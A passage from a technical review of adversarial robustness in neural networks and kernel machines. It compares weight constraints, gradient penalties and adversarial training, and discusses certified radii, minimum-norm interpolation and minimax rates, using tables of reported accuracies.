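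The two numbers that Bietti and colleagues measured are not enough to tell these explanations apart. A direct search for steep slopes away from the training images could do so, as could a tighter upper bound on the same networks. Without either, the rising product shows that a norm-based certificate for a PGD-trained network would be poor, but not that the network's true norm is large.

### Constraining the weights in other networks

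An earlier test of weight constraints had given more encouraging results. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) kept the rows of each weight matrix nearly orthonormal, so that all its singular values stayed close to 1. They also rescaled each convolutional layer to allow for overlapping patches, and used a weighted average instead of a sum where a network merges several branches. They attacked wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, the single-step attack. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with perturbation sizes as fractions of the image's ℓ2 length.

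| Training | Clean | FGSM, about 1/100 | FGSM, about 1/45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.63 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| Parseval | 96.28 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
| Ordinary, with adversarial examples | 95.49 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
| Parseval, with adversarial examples | 96.08 | 86.89 | 84.53 |

The constraint raised clean accuracy slightly and accuracy against the smaller perturbations by five points. Against the larger perturbations it added about two points, while training on adversarial examples added almost 18. Combining the two did not always help: on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, adding the constraint to adversarial training lowered accuracy at the largest perturbation from 51.78% to 39.56%.

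These figures are weak evidence by later standards. Perturbations at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 are more than twice as large as the largest in the table, and FGSM misses many perturbations that a multi-step attack would find. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a network trained on FGSM examples at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 84.89% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 0.00%. Cisse and colleagues also used only single-step examples for adversarial training, so the scores of their adversarially trained networks could fall sharply too under a stronger attack.

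Roth and colleagues tested the spectral norm penalty of Yoshida and Miyato against ten steps of PGD. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and increased the penalty until clean accuracy had fallen from 93.5% to 81.5%, about as far as it falls with adversarial training. The network was hardly more robust than an ordinary one, and the singular values of its local slope were almost unchanged. Estimating the spectral norms with ten power iterations instead of one made no difference.

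Batch normalisation may explain part of this failure. This common type of layer divides each feature by its spread across a batch of images. Halving the weights just before it halves both the feature and its spread, so the layer's output stays the same. A penalty can therefore shrink those weights without changing the function. Roth and colleagues used batch normalisation. Bietti and colleagues left it out to avoid interference with the spectral norms, but their spectral constraints also failed, so batch normalisation cannot be the whole explanation.

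Normalisation can also break the link between layer norms and the network's Lipschitz constant. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that for every depth m there are weight matrices with spectral norm exactly 1 for which

Lipschitz constant ≥ C · e^(γm),

where C and γ are positive and do not depend on m. Their main construction uses orthogonal weights and linear activations, so the growth can come only from normalisation.

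The construction starts with a batch in which some features are exact linear combinations of others, and an almost identical batch in which this dependence is very slightly broken. Exact dependence survives every layer, while normalisation magnifies the small deviation until the two batches are far apart. The theory predicts that noise does more harm if it adds patterns that the image does not already contain, meaning new singular directions of its pixel matrix. Soleymani and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images, where such noise reduced accuracy, confidence and margins much more than equally strong noise within the image's existing directions.

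The theorem proves that harmful weights exist, but it does not show that training finds them. It also applies to normalisation that uses the current batch, whereas deployed networks usually normalise with stored averages, which makes the layer a fixed linear map. A certificate can then include that map's norm in the product. The norm may be large, because dividing by a spread of 0.01 multiplies a feature by 100.

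A more favourable result for weight constraints comes from small networks without normalisation. Newhouse and colleagues compared two fully connected ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, both with about 45% clean accuracy. For one, they smoothly capped the singular values of every weight matrix during training and obtained a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. The other, trained with ordinary weight decay, had a bound of 7,618.8. Under ℓ2 attacks on 2,000 test images, the constrained network stayed more accurate as the attack radius grew.

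The constrained network was trained with Muon and the other with AdamW, so the constraint was not the only difference between them. The 45% is also far below the 91% that VGG-11 reaches on the same dataset with ordinary training. The constrained network gave the correct class a lower average probability on clean images, though this probability fell more slowly under attack. Because the margins also differ, a bound 500 times smaller does not mean radii 500 times larger.

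### Penalising the slope near each image

Roth and colleagues got a much better result when they penalised the network's slope at the training images instead of the norms of its weights. Near an input x, a ReLU network satisfies

f(x + δ) = f(x) + J(x)δ,

where the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of slopes of every score with respect to every pixel. Its spectral norm σ(J(x)) is the most that the scores can change per unit of ℓ2 perturbation in that linear region. Their training objective is

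average over the data of [ loss + (λ/2) σ(J(x))² ].

Power iteration computes σ(J(x)) when applied to the whole network instead of a single layer. This takes about as much computation as PGD training, since both alternate forward and backward passes through the network.

The resemblance to PGD is exact under certain conditions. Roth and colleagues prove that adversarial training is equivalent to a penalty on the local slope if

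- the attack maximises the distance ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ between the perturbed and clean scores;
- the whole perturbation ball lies inside one linear region;
- the attack's step size tends to infinity, so that each step keeps only the newest gradient direction.

The theorem covers any pairing of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms for the perturbation and the scores. In the squared version above, the penalty on the slope becomes a penalty on the squared change in the scores.

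The adversarial objective in this theorem adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, and finding the perturbation requires no label. It is therefore closer to the ‖f‖_δ penalty than to the usual min-max training, although it averages over the training images while ‖f‖_δ takes the worst one. The theorem does not cover the attacks practitioners normally use, which target the cross-entropy loss, so experiments are needed to test whether the connection holds for them.

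The theorem's prediction held well in the experiments. Networks trained adversarially with cross-entropy reached a clean accuracy of 83.6%, and those trained with the local slope penalty reached 84.6%. The two kinds of network had practically the same accuracy under ten-step PGD across a range of radii. Roth and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger residual network and with photographs of house numbers. The scores of both kinds of network also remained nearly linear in the perturbation up to the training radius, well beyond the single region that the theorem requires.

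Penalising the spectral norm of the whole network's Jacobian at the data points matched adversarial training for robustness, but penalising each weight matrix separately barely helped, even though both penalties were tuned to a similar loss of clean accuracy. The match was measured with PGD attacks, and Roth and colleagues report that using more attack steps did not change their conclusions.

### Gradient penalties under stronger attacks

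A local penalty that uses the gradient of the loss takes less computation, because the gradient needs only one backward pass. Roth and colleagues expected this penalty not to protect well enough against multi-step attacks, because one gradient corresponds to one round of power iteration and can miss the steepest direction.

Finlay and Oberman describe another way for it to fail. Let ℓ(x) be a loss that is negative exactly when the prediction is correct, such as the highest wrong score minus the correct one. If ω(ε) bounds the error of the linear approximation to ℓ over perturbations of size ε, then no such perturbation changes the prediction as long as

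( −ℓ(x) − ω(ε) ) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ ≥ ε,

with the gradient measured in the norm dual to the attacker's (ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks). The margin must be large, the gradient small and the function nearly linear. A gradient penalty acts directly only on the gradient. In a ReLU network the slope jumps when a unit switches on, so a small gradient at x gives no control over the slope a short distance away.

Finlay and Oberman reduce this problem by measuring the slope over a short step. They move a distance h = 0.01 in the gradient direction d and penalise

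( (ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h )²,

which also responds to changes in slope along the way. During training, ℓ is the ordinary loss.

They tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 with a residual network and four attacks: PGD, a gradient-free attack and two attacks designed to work when gradients are misleading. An image counted as broken if any attack succeeded. The table gives accuracies in per cent for 1,000 test images.

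| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ radius 2/255 | ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Strong gradient penalty | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
| PGD training at 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman report that adversarial training is about five points ahead of the gradient penalty, but their comparison at 8/255 uses the network adversarially trained at 2/255. The network trained at 8/255 is 12.7 points ahead, though it is also seven points worse on clean images. The gradient penalty gives real resistance to attack in less than half the training time, but it does not match PGD training at the larger radius.

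These robustness bounds are not certificates, because L and ω(ε) are estimated from samples. The version with a global L was vacuous for every ℓ∞ radius, and the version with ω(ε) was sometimes wrong. For a network trained with a weaker penalty, the ω(ε) version gave an upper bound of 19.4% on the error rate at radius 2/255, but attacks produced an error rate of 24.9%.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who used AutoAttack from the start, obtained the result that has best survived stronger testing. They started from a publicly available, ordinarily trained Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier with smooth activations, and trained it with a penalty on the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on clean ImageNet photographs. Clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 77.8%, compared with 77.2% for adversarial training from the same starting network.

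| ℓ∞ radius | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack (%) | Adversarial training, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 72.04 | 72.46 |
| 2/255 | 66.20 | 67.38 |
| 4/255 | 51.58 | 56.12 |

The penalty takes five passes through the network per batch, compared with eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. A slightly stronger penalty raised the accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy to about 76%. Adversarial training stayed ahead under a 100-step PGD attack at radii up to 32/255, but always by less than ten points.

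To find out why earlier attempts on ImageNet had done worse, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape, and trained every version with the same recipe.

| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean / AutoAttack (%) | Adversarial training: clean / AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9 / 6.8 | 59.5 / 31.6 |
| GeLU | 60.3 / 30.0 | 59.3 / 32.6 |
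| SiLU | 61.8 / 30.6 | 60.6 / 33.4 |

Changing from ReLU to GeLU raised AutoAttack accuracy by 23 points for the gradient penalty but only one point for adversarial training. With ReLU, the gradient is not a smooth function of the weights, so following the penalty's derivative may not reduce the penalty. Adversarial training evaluates the loss at the perturbed image, so it doesn't rely on the gradient staying the same between the original image and the perturbed one. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU networks may have trained successfully because they used a finite step, although their dataset and penalty strength were also different.

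These results counter the objection based on power iteration, at least for smooth networks. One gradient per image was enough to reach 92% of adversarial training's accuracy under attack.

Properties other than a small gradient can also make a network more robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges in each image, without penalising their length. Its accuracy was 76.8% on clean images and 35.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The gradient penalty gives much higher accuracy under this attack, while ordinary training gives 0%.

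### Accuracy with little training data

A norm penalty can also improve accuracy on new, unperturbed data, which is the usual purpose of regularisation. Bietti and colleagues tested this separately and found that the methods that improved this accuracy were not always the ones that resisted attack.

The first task used VGG-11, trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with data augmentation. In the second, the network had to recognise whether a protein belongs to a given family of related proteins, using 100 training sequences per family. The methods were tuned on 51 families and tested on 51 others. Protein results are scored by the partial area under the curve of true against false positives, where higher is better. The table gives these results without data augmentation.

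| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Protein score |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 51.3 | 0.432 |
| PGD training | 51.3 | 0.488 |
| Spectral projection | 54.1 | 0.583 |
| ‖f‖_δ penalty | 51.4 | 0.577 |
| ‖∇f‖ penalty | 54.8 | 0.566 |
| Loss-gradient penalty and projection | 55.3 | 0.581 |
| ‖f‖_δ penalty and projection | 54.0 | 0.631 |

Spectral projection improved accuracy in both tasks, although it had failed to make the same VGG-11 robust. PGD training had made the network robust, but on CIFAR-10 it gave no better accuracy than weight decay, which added only 0.6 points to the 50.7% of a network with no regularisation. Whether a method improves ordinary accuracy is therefore poor evidence of whether it makes a network robust.

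Bietti and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison on ten random sets of training images. Spectral projection and the ‖∇f‖ penalty both consistently beat weight decay, with p-values of about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸. Adding projection to a gradient penalty did not help significantly in this setting, but it did in several others, mostly without data augmentation.

They had chosen each method's settings with 10,000 labelled validation images, ten times the size of the training set. With a more realistic 1,000 validation images, the accuracies were 51.0% for weight decay, 52.9% for projection and 54.7% for the ‖∇f‖ penalty. The advantage of projection shrank, while that of the gradient penalty stayed about the same.

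Penalties based on shifts and warps improved accuracy on handwritten digits. With 300 training digits, accuracy was 89.3% with weight decay and 92.4% with deformed copies added to the training set. The ‖f‖_δ penalty gave 94.2% without using deformations, the deformation penalty gave 94.4%, and the two together gave 95.2%. The combination also beat each penalty alone in tests on ten random subsets.

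### Results side by side

The attacks, radii and networks differ between the rows below, so the results can't be used to rank the methods. Each change in accuracy is relative to ordinary training in the same experiment.

| Method | Setting | Effect on clean accuracy | Effect under attack | Anything certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral constraints | Bietti and colleagues: VGG-11, CIFAR-10, 40-step ℓ2 PGD | lower with tight limits | not robust alone; useful with PGD training | no |
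| ‖f‖_δ penalty | same | lower as the penalty grows | useful at large radii | no |
| Near-orthonormal weights | Cisse and colleagues: wide residual network, CIFAR-10, one-step FGSM | 95.6% to 96.3% | 67.2% to 69.1% at the largest perturbation | no |
| Spectral penalty on each layer | Roth and colleagues: seven-layer network, CIFAR-10, ten-step PGD | 93.5% to 81.5% | almost none | no |
| Penalty on the local slope | same | 93.5% to 84.6% | equal to adversarial training | no |
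| Loss-gradient penalty | Finlay and Oberman: residual network, CIFAR-10, four attacks, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 95.6% to 91.0% | 1.1% to 41.3%; PGD training 54.0% | no, only estimated bounds |
| Loss-gradient penalty, smooth activations | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues: Swin Transformer, ImageNet, AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 84.2% to 77.8% | 0% to 51.6%; adversarial training 56.1% | no |
| Capped singular values | Newhouse and colleagues: small fully connected network, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attacks | matched at about 45% | higher accuracy at larger radii | a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 |

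## Are kernel models robust when their norm is known?

Norm regularisation may have failed in some deep networks because a small norm does not protect a classifier, or because training never controlled the true norm. Kernel machines help to separate these explanations, since their norm takes only one matrix calculation. A kernel machine is a weighted sum of kernels centred on the n training inputs, with weights αᵢ, so the earlier norm formula becomes

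‖f‖²_H = αᵀKα,

where α lists the weights and K is the matrix of similarities between the training inputs. The function that runs is itself a member of the RKHS. Its certificate therefore needs neither a smoothed substitute nor a product of layer norms.

The standard training method, kernel ridge regression, minimises the average squared error plus λ‖f‖²_H. Its solution is α = (K + nλI)⁻¹y, where y lists the labels. As λ approaches zero, the function comes to fit every label exactly and its squared norm approaches yᵀK⁻¹y.

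### Training against perturbed features

Adversarial training remains hard for a kernel machine, because f is curved in x and the worst perturbation has no formula. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, avoid the search by letting the attacker perturb the feature vector instead of the input. The attacker adds any vector d with ‖d‖_H ≤ δ to Φ(xᵢ), which changes the prediction by ⟨f, d⟩. This change can take any value between −δ‖f‖_H and δ‖f‖_H, and the attacker reaches the ends by pointing d along f or against it. The worst squared error is therefore exactly

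( |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + δ‖f‖_H )².

Xu and colleagues proved that robust training equals training with a norm penalty for SVMs, but this equality requires all the training points to share one budget. Here each point has its own budget. The squared error has no flat region, so the attacker can raise it at every point.

Expanding the square and averaging over the data gives

average squared error + 2δ‖f‖_H · (average absolute error) + δ²‖f‖²_H.

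The middle term strengthens the regularisation when the errors are large, which ordinary ridge regression does not do. To minimise the whole expression, Ribeiro and colleagues use the identity

(a + b)² = min over 0 < η < 1 of a²/η + b²/(1 − η),

whose minimum is at η = a/(a + b). With a as the absolute error and b as δ‖f‖_H, fixing η at each point turns the problem into a weighted ridge regression. The algorithm alternates between the two:

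1. Start with all weights wᵢ = 1 and λ = δ.
2. Solve kernel ridge regression with these weights.
3. Compute the absolute errors |rᵢ|, then set wᵢ = 1 + δ‖f‖_H/|rᵢ| and λ = δ² + δ · (average |rᵢ|)/‖f‖_H.
4. Return to step 2 until the solution settles.

Adding a small constant keeps the weights finite when an error is close to zero. The method usually needs only a few rounds, each taking on the order of n³ operations.

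Updating λ also has a statistical advantage. The best ridge penalty depends on the ratio of the noise level σ to the norm R of the true function. This ratio is not known in advance, but the algorithm estimates it from the errors and the current norm. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1 and δ proportional to 1/√n, the bound of Ribeiro and colleagues on the error at the training inputs is of order σR/√n. Ridge regression has a bound of the same order if λ is tuned to σ/R, but if λ is only set proportional to 1/√n, its bound is of order (σ² + R²)/√n. With σ = 0.1 and R = 5, this untuned ridge bound is about 50 times that of Ribeiro and colleagues, ignoring constants. Both bounds are for unperturbed inputs.

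### Which input attacks does the feature loss cover?

If input perturbations move the feature vector by at most δ, the feature loss covers them, so it is an upper bound on the worst squared error under input attacks. The bound can be loose because many feature perturbations correspond to no input.

For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), the squared feature distance between inputs a distance r apart is 2 − 2exp(−γr²). Requiring this to be at most δ² gives

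r ≤ √( (1/γ) · log( 2 / (2 − δ²) ) ).

The paper's list of kernels has δ where it should have δ² for the Gaussian, exponential and Laplacian kernels. The difference is large for small δ. For the Gaussian kernel with γ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the correct radius is 0.071, but the printed formula gives 0.226. A perturbation of length 0.226 moves the feature vector by 0.316, more than three times the allowed δ, so the feature loss does not cover it. With γ = 1/2, as in the earlier two-point example, the correct radius is 0.1001, which is consistent with that kernel's non-expansive feature map.

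For rough kernels, the same δ covers much smaller input perturbations. With the exponential kernel and γ = 1, a δ of 0.1 covers perturbations only up to 0.005.

### Regression with and without attacks

Ribeiro and colleagues compared their adversarial method with kernel ridge regression on clean data from several regression benchmarks. They used cross-validation to choose both λ and the kernel width for ridge regression, but only the width for the adversarial method, which used a default δ. The adversarial method did as well or better.

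They also attacked models trained on Abalone, a dataset for predicting the age of shellfish from physical measurements. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the labels that the model explains. A negative value means that the model does worse than always predicting the average.

| Training | No attack | ℓ2 radius 0.01 | ℓ2 radius 0.1 | ℓ∞ radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, tuned λ | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
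| Feature attacks, δ ∝ 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature attacks, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature attacks, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| ℓ2 input attacks | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| ℓ∞ input attacks | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The default δ improved resistance to the larger attacks without reducing clean accuracy. A larger δ gave the highest accuracy under the strongest attack but reduced clean accuracy by a third.

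Training on feature attacks even beat training on input attacks, which Ribeiro and colleagues attribute to easier optimisation. But the comparison is weak. The paper gives the training radius for input attacks as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another, so the largest test attacks may have been twice as large as those in training. The input-trained models were also barely more robust than ridge regression, which suggests their training did not find a good solution.

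These scores come from attacks, so they are upper estimates. For each test point, the feature loss ( |y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖_H )² is a proven upper bound on the squared error under any input perturbation that moves the features by at most δ. Averaging this loss over the test set would therefore certify a minimum R².

### Image classifiers under attack

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) carried out a much broader set of attacks on five image datasets: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters), QMNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They trained kernel machines with the squared loss (ridge regression), the hinge loss (SVMs) and the logistic loss, mostly with Gaussian or Laplacian kernels. For comparison, they trained fully connected networks, the small convolutional network LeNet-5 and a large wide residual network.

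For each model, they reported accuracy under 100 steps of PGD or under the cross-entropy attack from AutoAttack, whichever was lower. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD at ℓ∞ radii of 0, 8/255 and 20/255.

| Model | FashionMNIST | KMNIST | QMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 93.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 98.6 / 95.0 / 30.7 | 99.5 / 98.3 / 75.9 |
| LeNet-5 | 90.5 / 26.9 / 0.2 | 95.5 / 87.3 / 57.6 | 98.9 / 96.4 / 79.7 |
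| Ridge regression, Laplacian kernel | 90.3 / 66.3 / 30.4 | 92.6 / 86.7 / 69.5 | 98.2 / 96.5 / 89.6 |

On FashionMNIST at 8/255, the kernel machine beat LeNet by 39 points with almost the same clean accuracy. Yadav and colleagues report gaps of up to 40 points in ten-class tasks. The largest gap they describe in two-class tasks is 70.3 points, between Gaussian logistic regression and a fully connected network, both distinguishing T-shirts from bags at 20/255.

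The kernel machine's advantage depends on the dataset and the perturbation radius. At 8/255, it was slightly less accurate than both networks on KMNIST and about equal to LeNet on QMNIST. It was more accurate than both networks on these datasets only under larger perturbations.

Some kernel machines also matched or beat adversarially trained networks. Under ℓ2 attacks, Laplacian ridge regression performed about as well as networks trained at radius 1. On KMNIST at ℓ∞ radius 40/255, Gaussian logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, while an adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0% and a fully connected network 20.1%. But this attack radius was 2.5 times the 16/255 used to train the networks. The result shows that the kernel machine's accuracy falls more slowly beyond the training radius, although it doesn't establish that the kernel machine beats adversarial training at that radius.

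Yadav and colleagues also estimated the distance from individual images to the decision boundary by repeating the attack at different radii. For the median KMNIST image, the perturbation needed to change the kernel logistic model's prediction was nearly twice as large as for the adversarially trained networks. However, the kernel logistic model had lower clean accuracy than most of the other models.

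Adding adversarial training made the Gaussian logistic model even more robust. The method keeps the RKHS norm penalty and approximates the inner maximum with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient at each training image. It requires a smooth kernel. Training took about 24 hours on FashionMNIST, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression and 12 minutes for an adversarially trained LeNet.

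### How reliable are the attacks?

To check for misleading gradients, Yadav and colleagues repeated their tests with SPSA, which does not use the model's gradient. It estimates the gradient from the difference in loss between two inputs on opposite sides of the current one, along a random direction. For most models, SPSA found fewer harmful perturbations than PGD, which the researchers take as evidence that the gradients were not misleading.

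The exception was a model that approximates the Laplacian kernel with tens of thousands of random features. On KMNIST at 8/255, its accuracy was 84.6% under PGD but only 30.1% under SPSA. The random features contain very high frequencies, so the function can oscillate sharply between inputs even when the features approximate the kernel well on average. This would show up in the norm certificate, because such frequencies make the Lipschitz constant of the random feature map very large.

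A high score under SPSA is weak evidence of robustness, though. The attack estimated each gradient from 16 random directions, or 32 for logistic regression, in a space of 784 pixels. On KMNIST at 32/255, a Gaussian SVM scored 71.1% under SPSA but 13.7% under PGD.

All the attacks also used the cross-entropy loss, which may suit ridge regression poorly. Ridge regression trains each class score towards 0 or 1, and for scores in that range softmax gives no class a probability above about 23%. The attack therefore pushes towards all nine wrong classes instead of concentrating on the closest. An attack on the margin would probably find more failures. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, but think this unlikely because the loss should be smooth.

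Several of their own results favour networks:

- On CIFAR-10 they tested only five two-class tasks. Kernel machines beat the fully connected network by up to four points on four of the five, but LeNet matched them under ℓ2 attacks and did better under ℓ∞ attacks.
- On Adult, a table of census records, the fully connected network kept 64.2% accuracy under the smallest attack and kernel ridge regression 51.2%.
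- On Phishing, a table of website features, the corresponding figures were 42.0% and 31.1%. A recursive feature machine, which adapts its kernel to the data, kept 63.5%.

Adapting the kernel can also reduce robustness. On SVHN, it raised a Gaussian model's clean accuracy from 62.6% to 82.5% but lowered its accuracy at 8/255 from 34.4% to 21.3%.

### What could the known norm certify?

Yadav and colleagues give no guarantees, but some could be computed from the norms of their models. With several classes, the certificate is the margin divided by the norm of the difference between two class scores. For ridge regression, the training targets for this difference are +1 on one class, −1 on the other and 0 on the rest.

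When the kernel is narrow, different training images have almost no similarity, so K is close to the identity matrix and the squared norm is close to the sum of the squared targets. FashionMNIST has 6,000 training images per class, so the squared norm is about 12,000 and the norm about 110. A margin of 1 certifies a feature distance of only 0.009.

The usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows a 784-pixel image to move by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.88. For a Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)) with length scale σ = 2, certifying that distance requires a norm of at most 2.3 times the margin. The certified radius can be tiny even when the norm is known exactly. Wider kernels make images more similar and can greatly lower the norm, so whether a certificate is useful has to be calculated for each model.

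The experiments also suggest that a norm certificate does not explain the measured robustness. Smoother kernels, whose norms usually certify more robustness, were less robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST. Shorter length scales generally made the Laplacian kernel more robust to large perturbations, although they make the feature vector move further for the same change in the input. A plausible reason is that a kernel machine with a short length scale behaves like a nearest-neighbour classifier. Its prediction depends on the closest training images, and images from different classes are usually far apart.

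A certificate for such a model can use the coefficients αᵢ directly. Write κ(t) for the kernel's value at distance t, and assume that it falls as t grows. A perturbation of length r can change the distance to any training input by at most r, so everywhere within r of x the output is at least

If a kernel model has the form f(x) = Σ αᵢ κ(‖x − xᵢ‖) and κ is non-increasing, then its output at every point within distance r of x is at least Σ over αᵢ > 0 of αᵢ κ(‖x − xᵢ‖ + r) − Σ over αᵢ < 0 of |αᵢ| κ(max(0, ‖x − xᵢ‖ − r)).

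If this number is positive, no perturbation of length r can make the output negative. In the two-point example, the new bound certifies any radius below 1, the true distance to the boundary. The norm formula certified only 0.66 with the Gaussian kernel and 0.22 with the exponential kernel. With many training points, the new bound can be loose because it allows combinations of movements towards some points and away from others that no single perturbation could produce.

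### Why the smallest norm can still be large

Ridge regression with a very small λ and a very wide network trained for a long time both approach the minimum-norm interpolant, the function with the smallest RKHS norm among those that fit every label exactly. If the labels are noisy, even this smallest norm may be large.

Suppose two training inputs are 0.01 apart, the true value at both is 1, and noise makes the labels 1.1 and 0.9. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the minimum-norm interpolant has norm 20, because it must fall by 0.2 over a distance of 0.01. If both labels were 1, the norm would be 1.

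Independent noise with variance σ² adds σ² times the trace of K⁻¹ to the expected squared norm. The trace is the sum of the reciprocals of K's eigenvalues, so one eigenvalue close to zero can make it very large. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) prove in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* that the smallest eigenvalue for the NTK is proportional to the smallest distance between two training inputs, up to constant factors.

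Stopping the training early avoids most of this cost. When a very wide network trains by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), it fits a fraction

1 − exp(−tμ/n)

of the labels' component along each eigenvector of K by time t, where μ is the eigenvalue. In the example, the average of the two labels has an eigenvalue of about 2, and their difference has one of about 0.00005. At t = 5, training has fitted 99.3% of the average but only 0.01% of the difference. The function then predicts about 0.993 at both inputs and has a norm of about 0.993 instead of 20.

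### The best possible rate, and how interpolation misses it

Hou and colleagues ask how well any regression method could do under attack. The labels are f*(X) plus noise, where f* is the true function and the input X lies in the d-dimensional unit cube. The attacker moves X by at most r in the ℓ2 norm. The adversarial risk is the expected value of the largest (f̂(x′) − f*(X))² over all inputs x′ within r of X, where f̂ is the learned function.

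They assume that f* has smoothness s, which for a whole number s means that its derivatives up to order s have finite average squares, and that a norm combining these derivatives has a fixed limit. For the worst such f*, the smallest adversarial risk that any method can achieve from n examples is of order

r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

This is the minimax rate. The first term comes from the attack and does not shrink as n grows, because the true function's value can change when the input moves. For s ≥ 1 this term is r², so halving the radius divides it by four. The second term is the usual error from having limited data.

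The NTK's RKHS contains the functions with s = (d + 1)/2. In one dimension, this gives a rate of r² + n^(−2/3). Hou and colleagues prove that an NTK estimator stopped at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)) achieves the minimax rate when s > d/2. A sufficiently wide network achieves it too. Stopping at this time keeps the expected squared norm bounded as n grows, which limits how far the output can move under attack.

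Training to convergence has the opposite effect. If the noise is Gaussian and nr^d grows without limit, the minimum-norm interpolant has an adversarial risk of at least

D · log(nr^d),

for some positive constant D. The reason is simple. The attacker can move the input onto any training point within reach, where the interpolant reproduces the label's noise. There are roughly nr^d such points, and the attacker chooses the one with the worst noise.

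For example, with 1,000 training points in one dimension and r = 0.05, the attacker can usually reach about 100 of them. If the noise has standard deviation 0.3, the largest of 100 noise values is typically about 0.75. This argument applies to any function that fits every label, so changing the kernel would not remove the problem. Hou and colleagues prove that adversarial risk diverges even for a kernel with narrow spikes, designed so that its interpolant has vanishing error on clean inputs.

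In their experiments, adversarial risk fell and then rose during training on one-dimensional data, five-dimensional data and a medical dataset with ten features. The late rise was large in one dimension but levelled off on the other two datasets. A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained on ten points, developed sharp peaks at the noisy labels.

### Can interpolation hurt without noise?

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues, 2021), which Hou and colleagues cite, shows that high-dimensional regression estimators that fit their data exactly can be vulnerable even with perfect labels.

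The feature loss of Ribeiro and colleagues shows one way this can happen. Suppose f fits labels of ±1 exactly. Multiplying f by 1 − η creates an error of η at every training point but reduces the attacker's effect from δ‖f‖_H to (1 − η)δ‖f‖_H. This lowers the worst error whenever δ‖f‖_H > 1, which means that the attack radius is larger than the certified radius at every training point. Fitting the labels less closely is then better, even though they contain no noise.

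Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, remove both noise and limited data. Their networks learn a quadratic function of d Gaussian inputs from unlimited examples. They measure vulnerability by the average squared length of the gradient, divided by the same quantity for the true function. When m hidden units with quadratic activations are all trained,

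relative test error + relative vulnerability → 1

as m and d grow in proportion. A network with m < d learns only the m most important directions. If all directions matter equally and m is a quarter of d, the vulnerability is 0.25 and the error is 0.75, so the network is flatter than the true function because it ignores most of it.

The same sum holds for random features when the network is much wider than the input, and for the neural tangent model when all directions matter equally. In these cases, a model that fits well has the same steepness as the true function.

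A network's random starting weights can make it more vulnerable. Dohmatob and Bietti find that in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely move, a large random initialisation adds its own slope to the trained network without changing the test error. An exact fit should remove this slope, because the trainable part of their quadratic model can cancel the initial function. The effect is easier to explain when training stops early or uses few examples, since the initial function then remains away from the data. Hou and colleagues avoid the effect by starting with the difference between two identical networks, which is zero everywhere.

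### When adversarial training makes the function steeper

Adversarial training can itself overfit. Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, study it in an RKHS with a small input radius ε and a norm penalty λ. Near a training input, the worst squared error is approximately

( |y − f(x)| + ε‖∇f(x)‖ )²,

so training can reduce the loss by fitting the label and flattening the function at that point. When λ is much smaller than ε², the solution fits the labels and has zero slope at every training input. When λ is much larger than ε², it is close to ordinary kernel ridge regression. (The paper's list of special cases gives these limits the other way round, but they follow from minimising the objective.)

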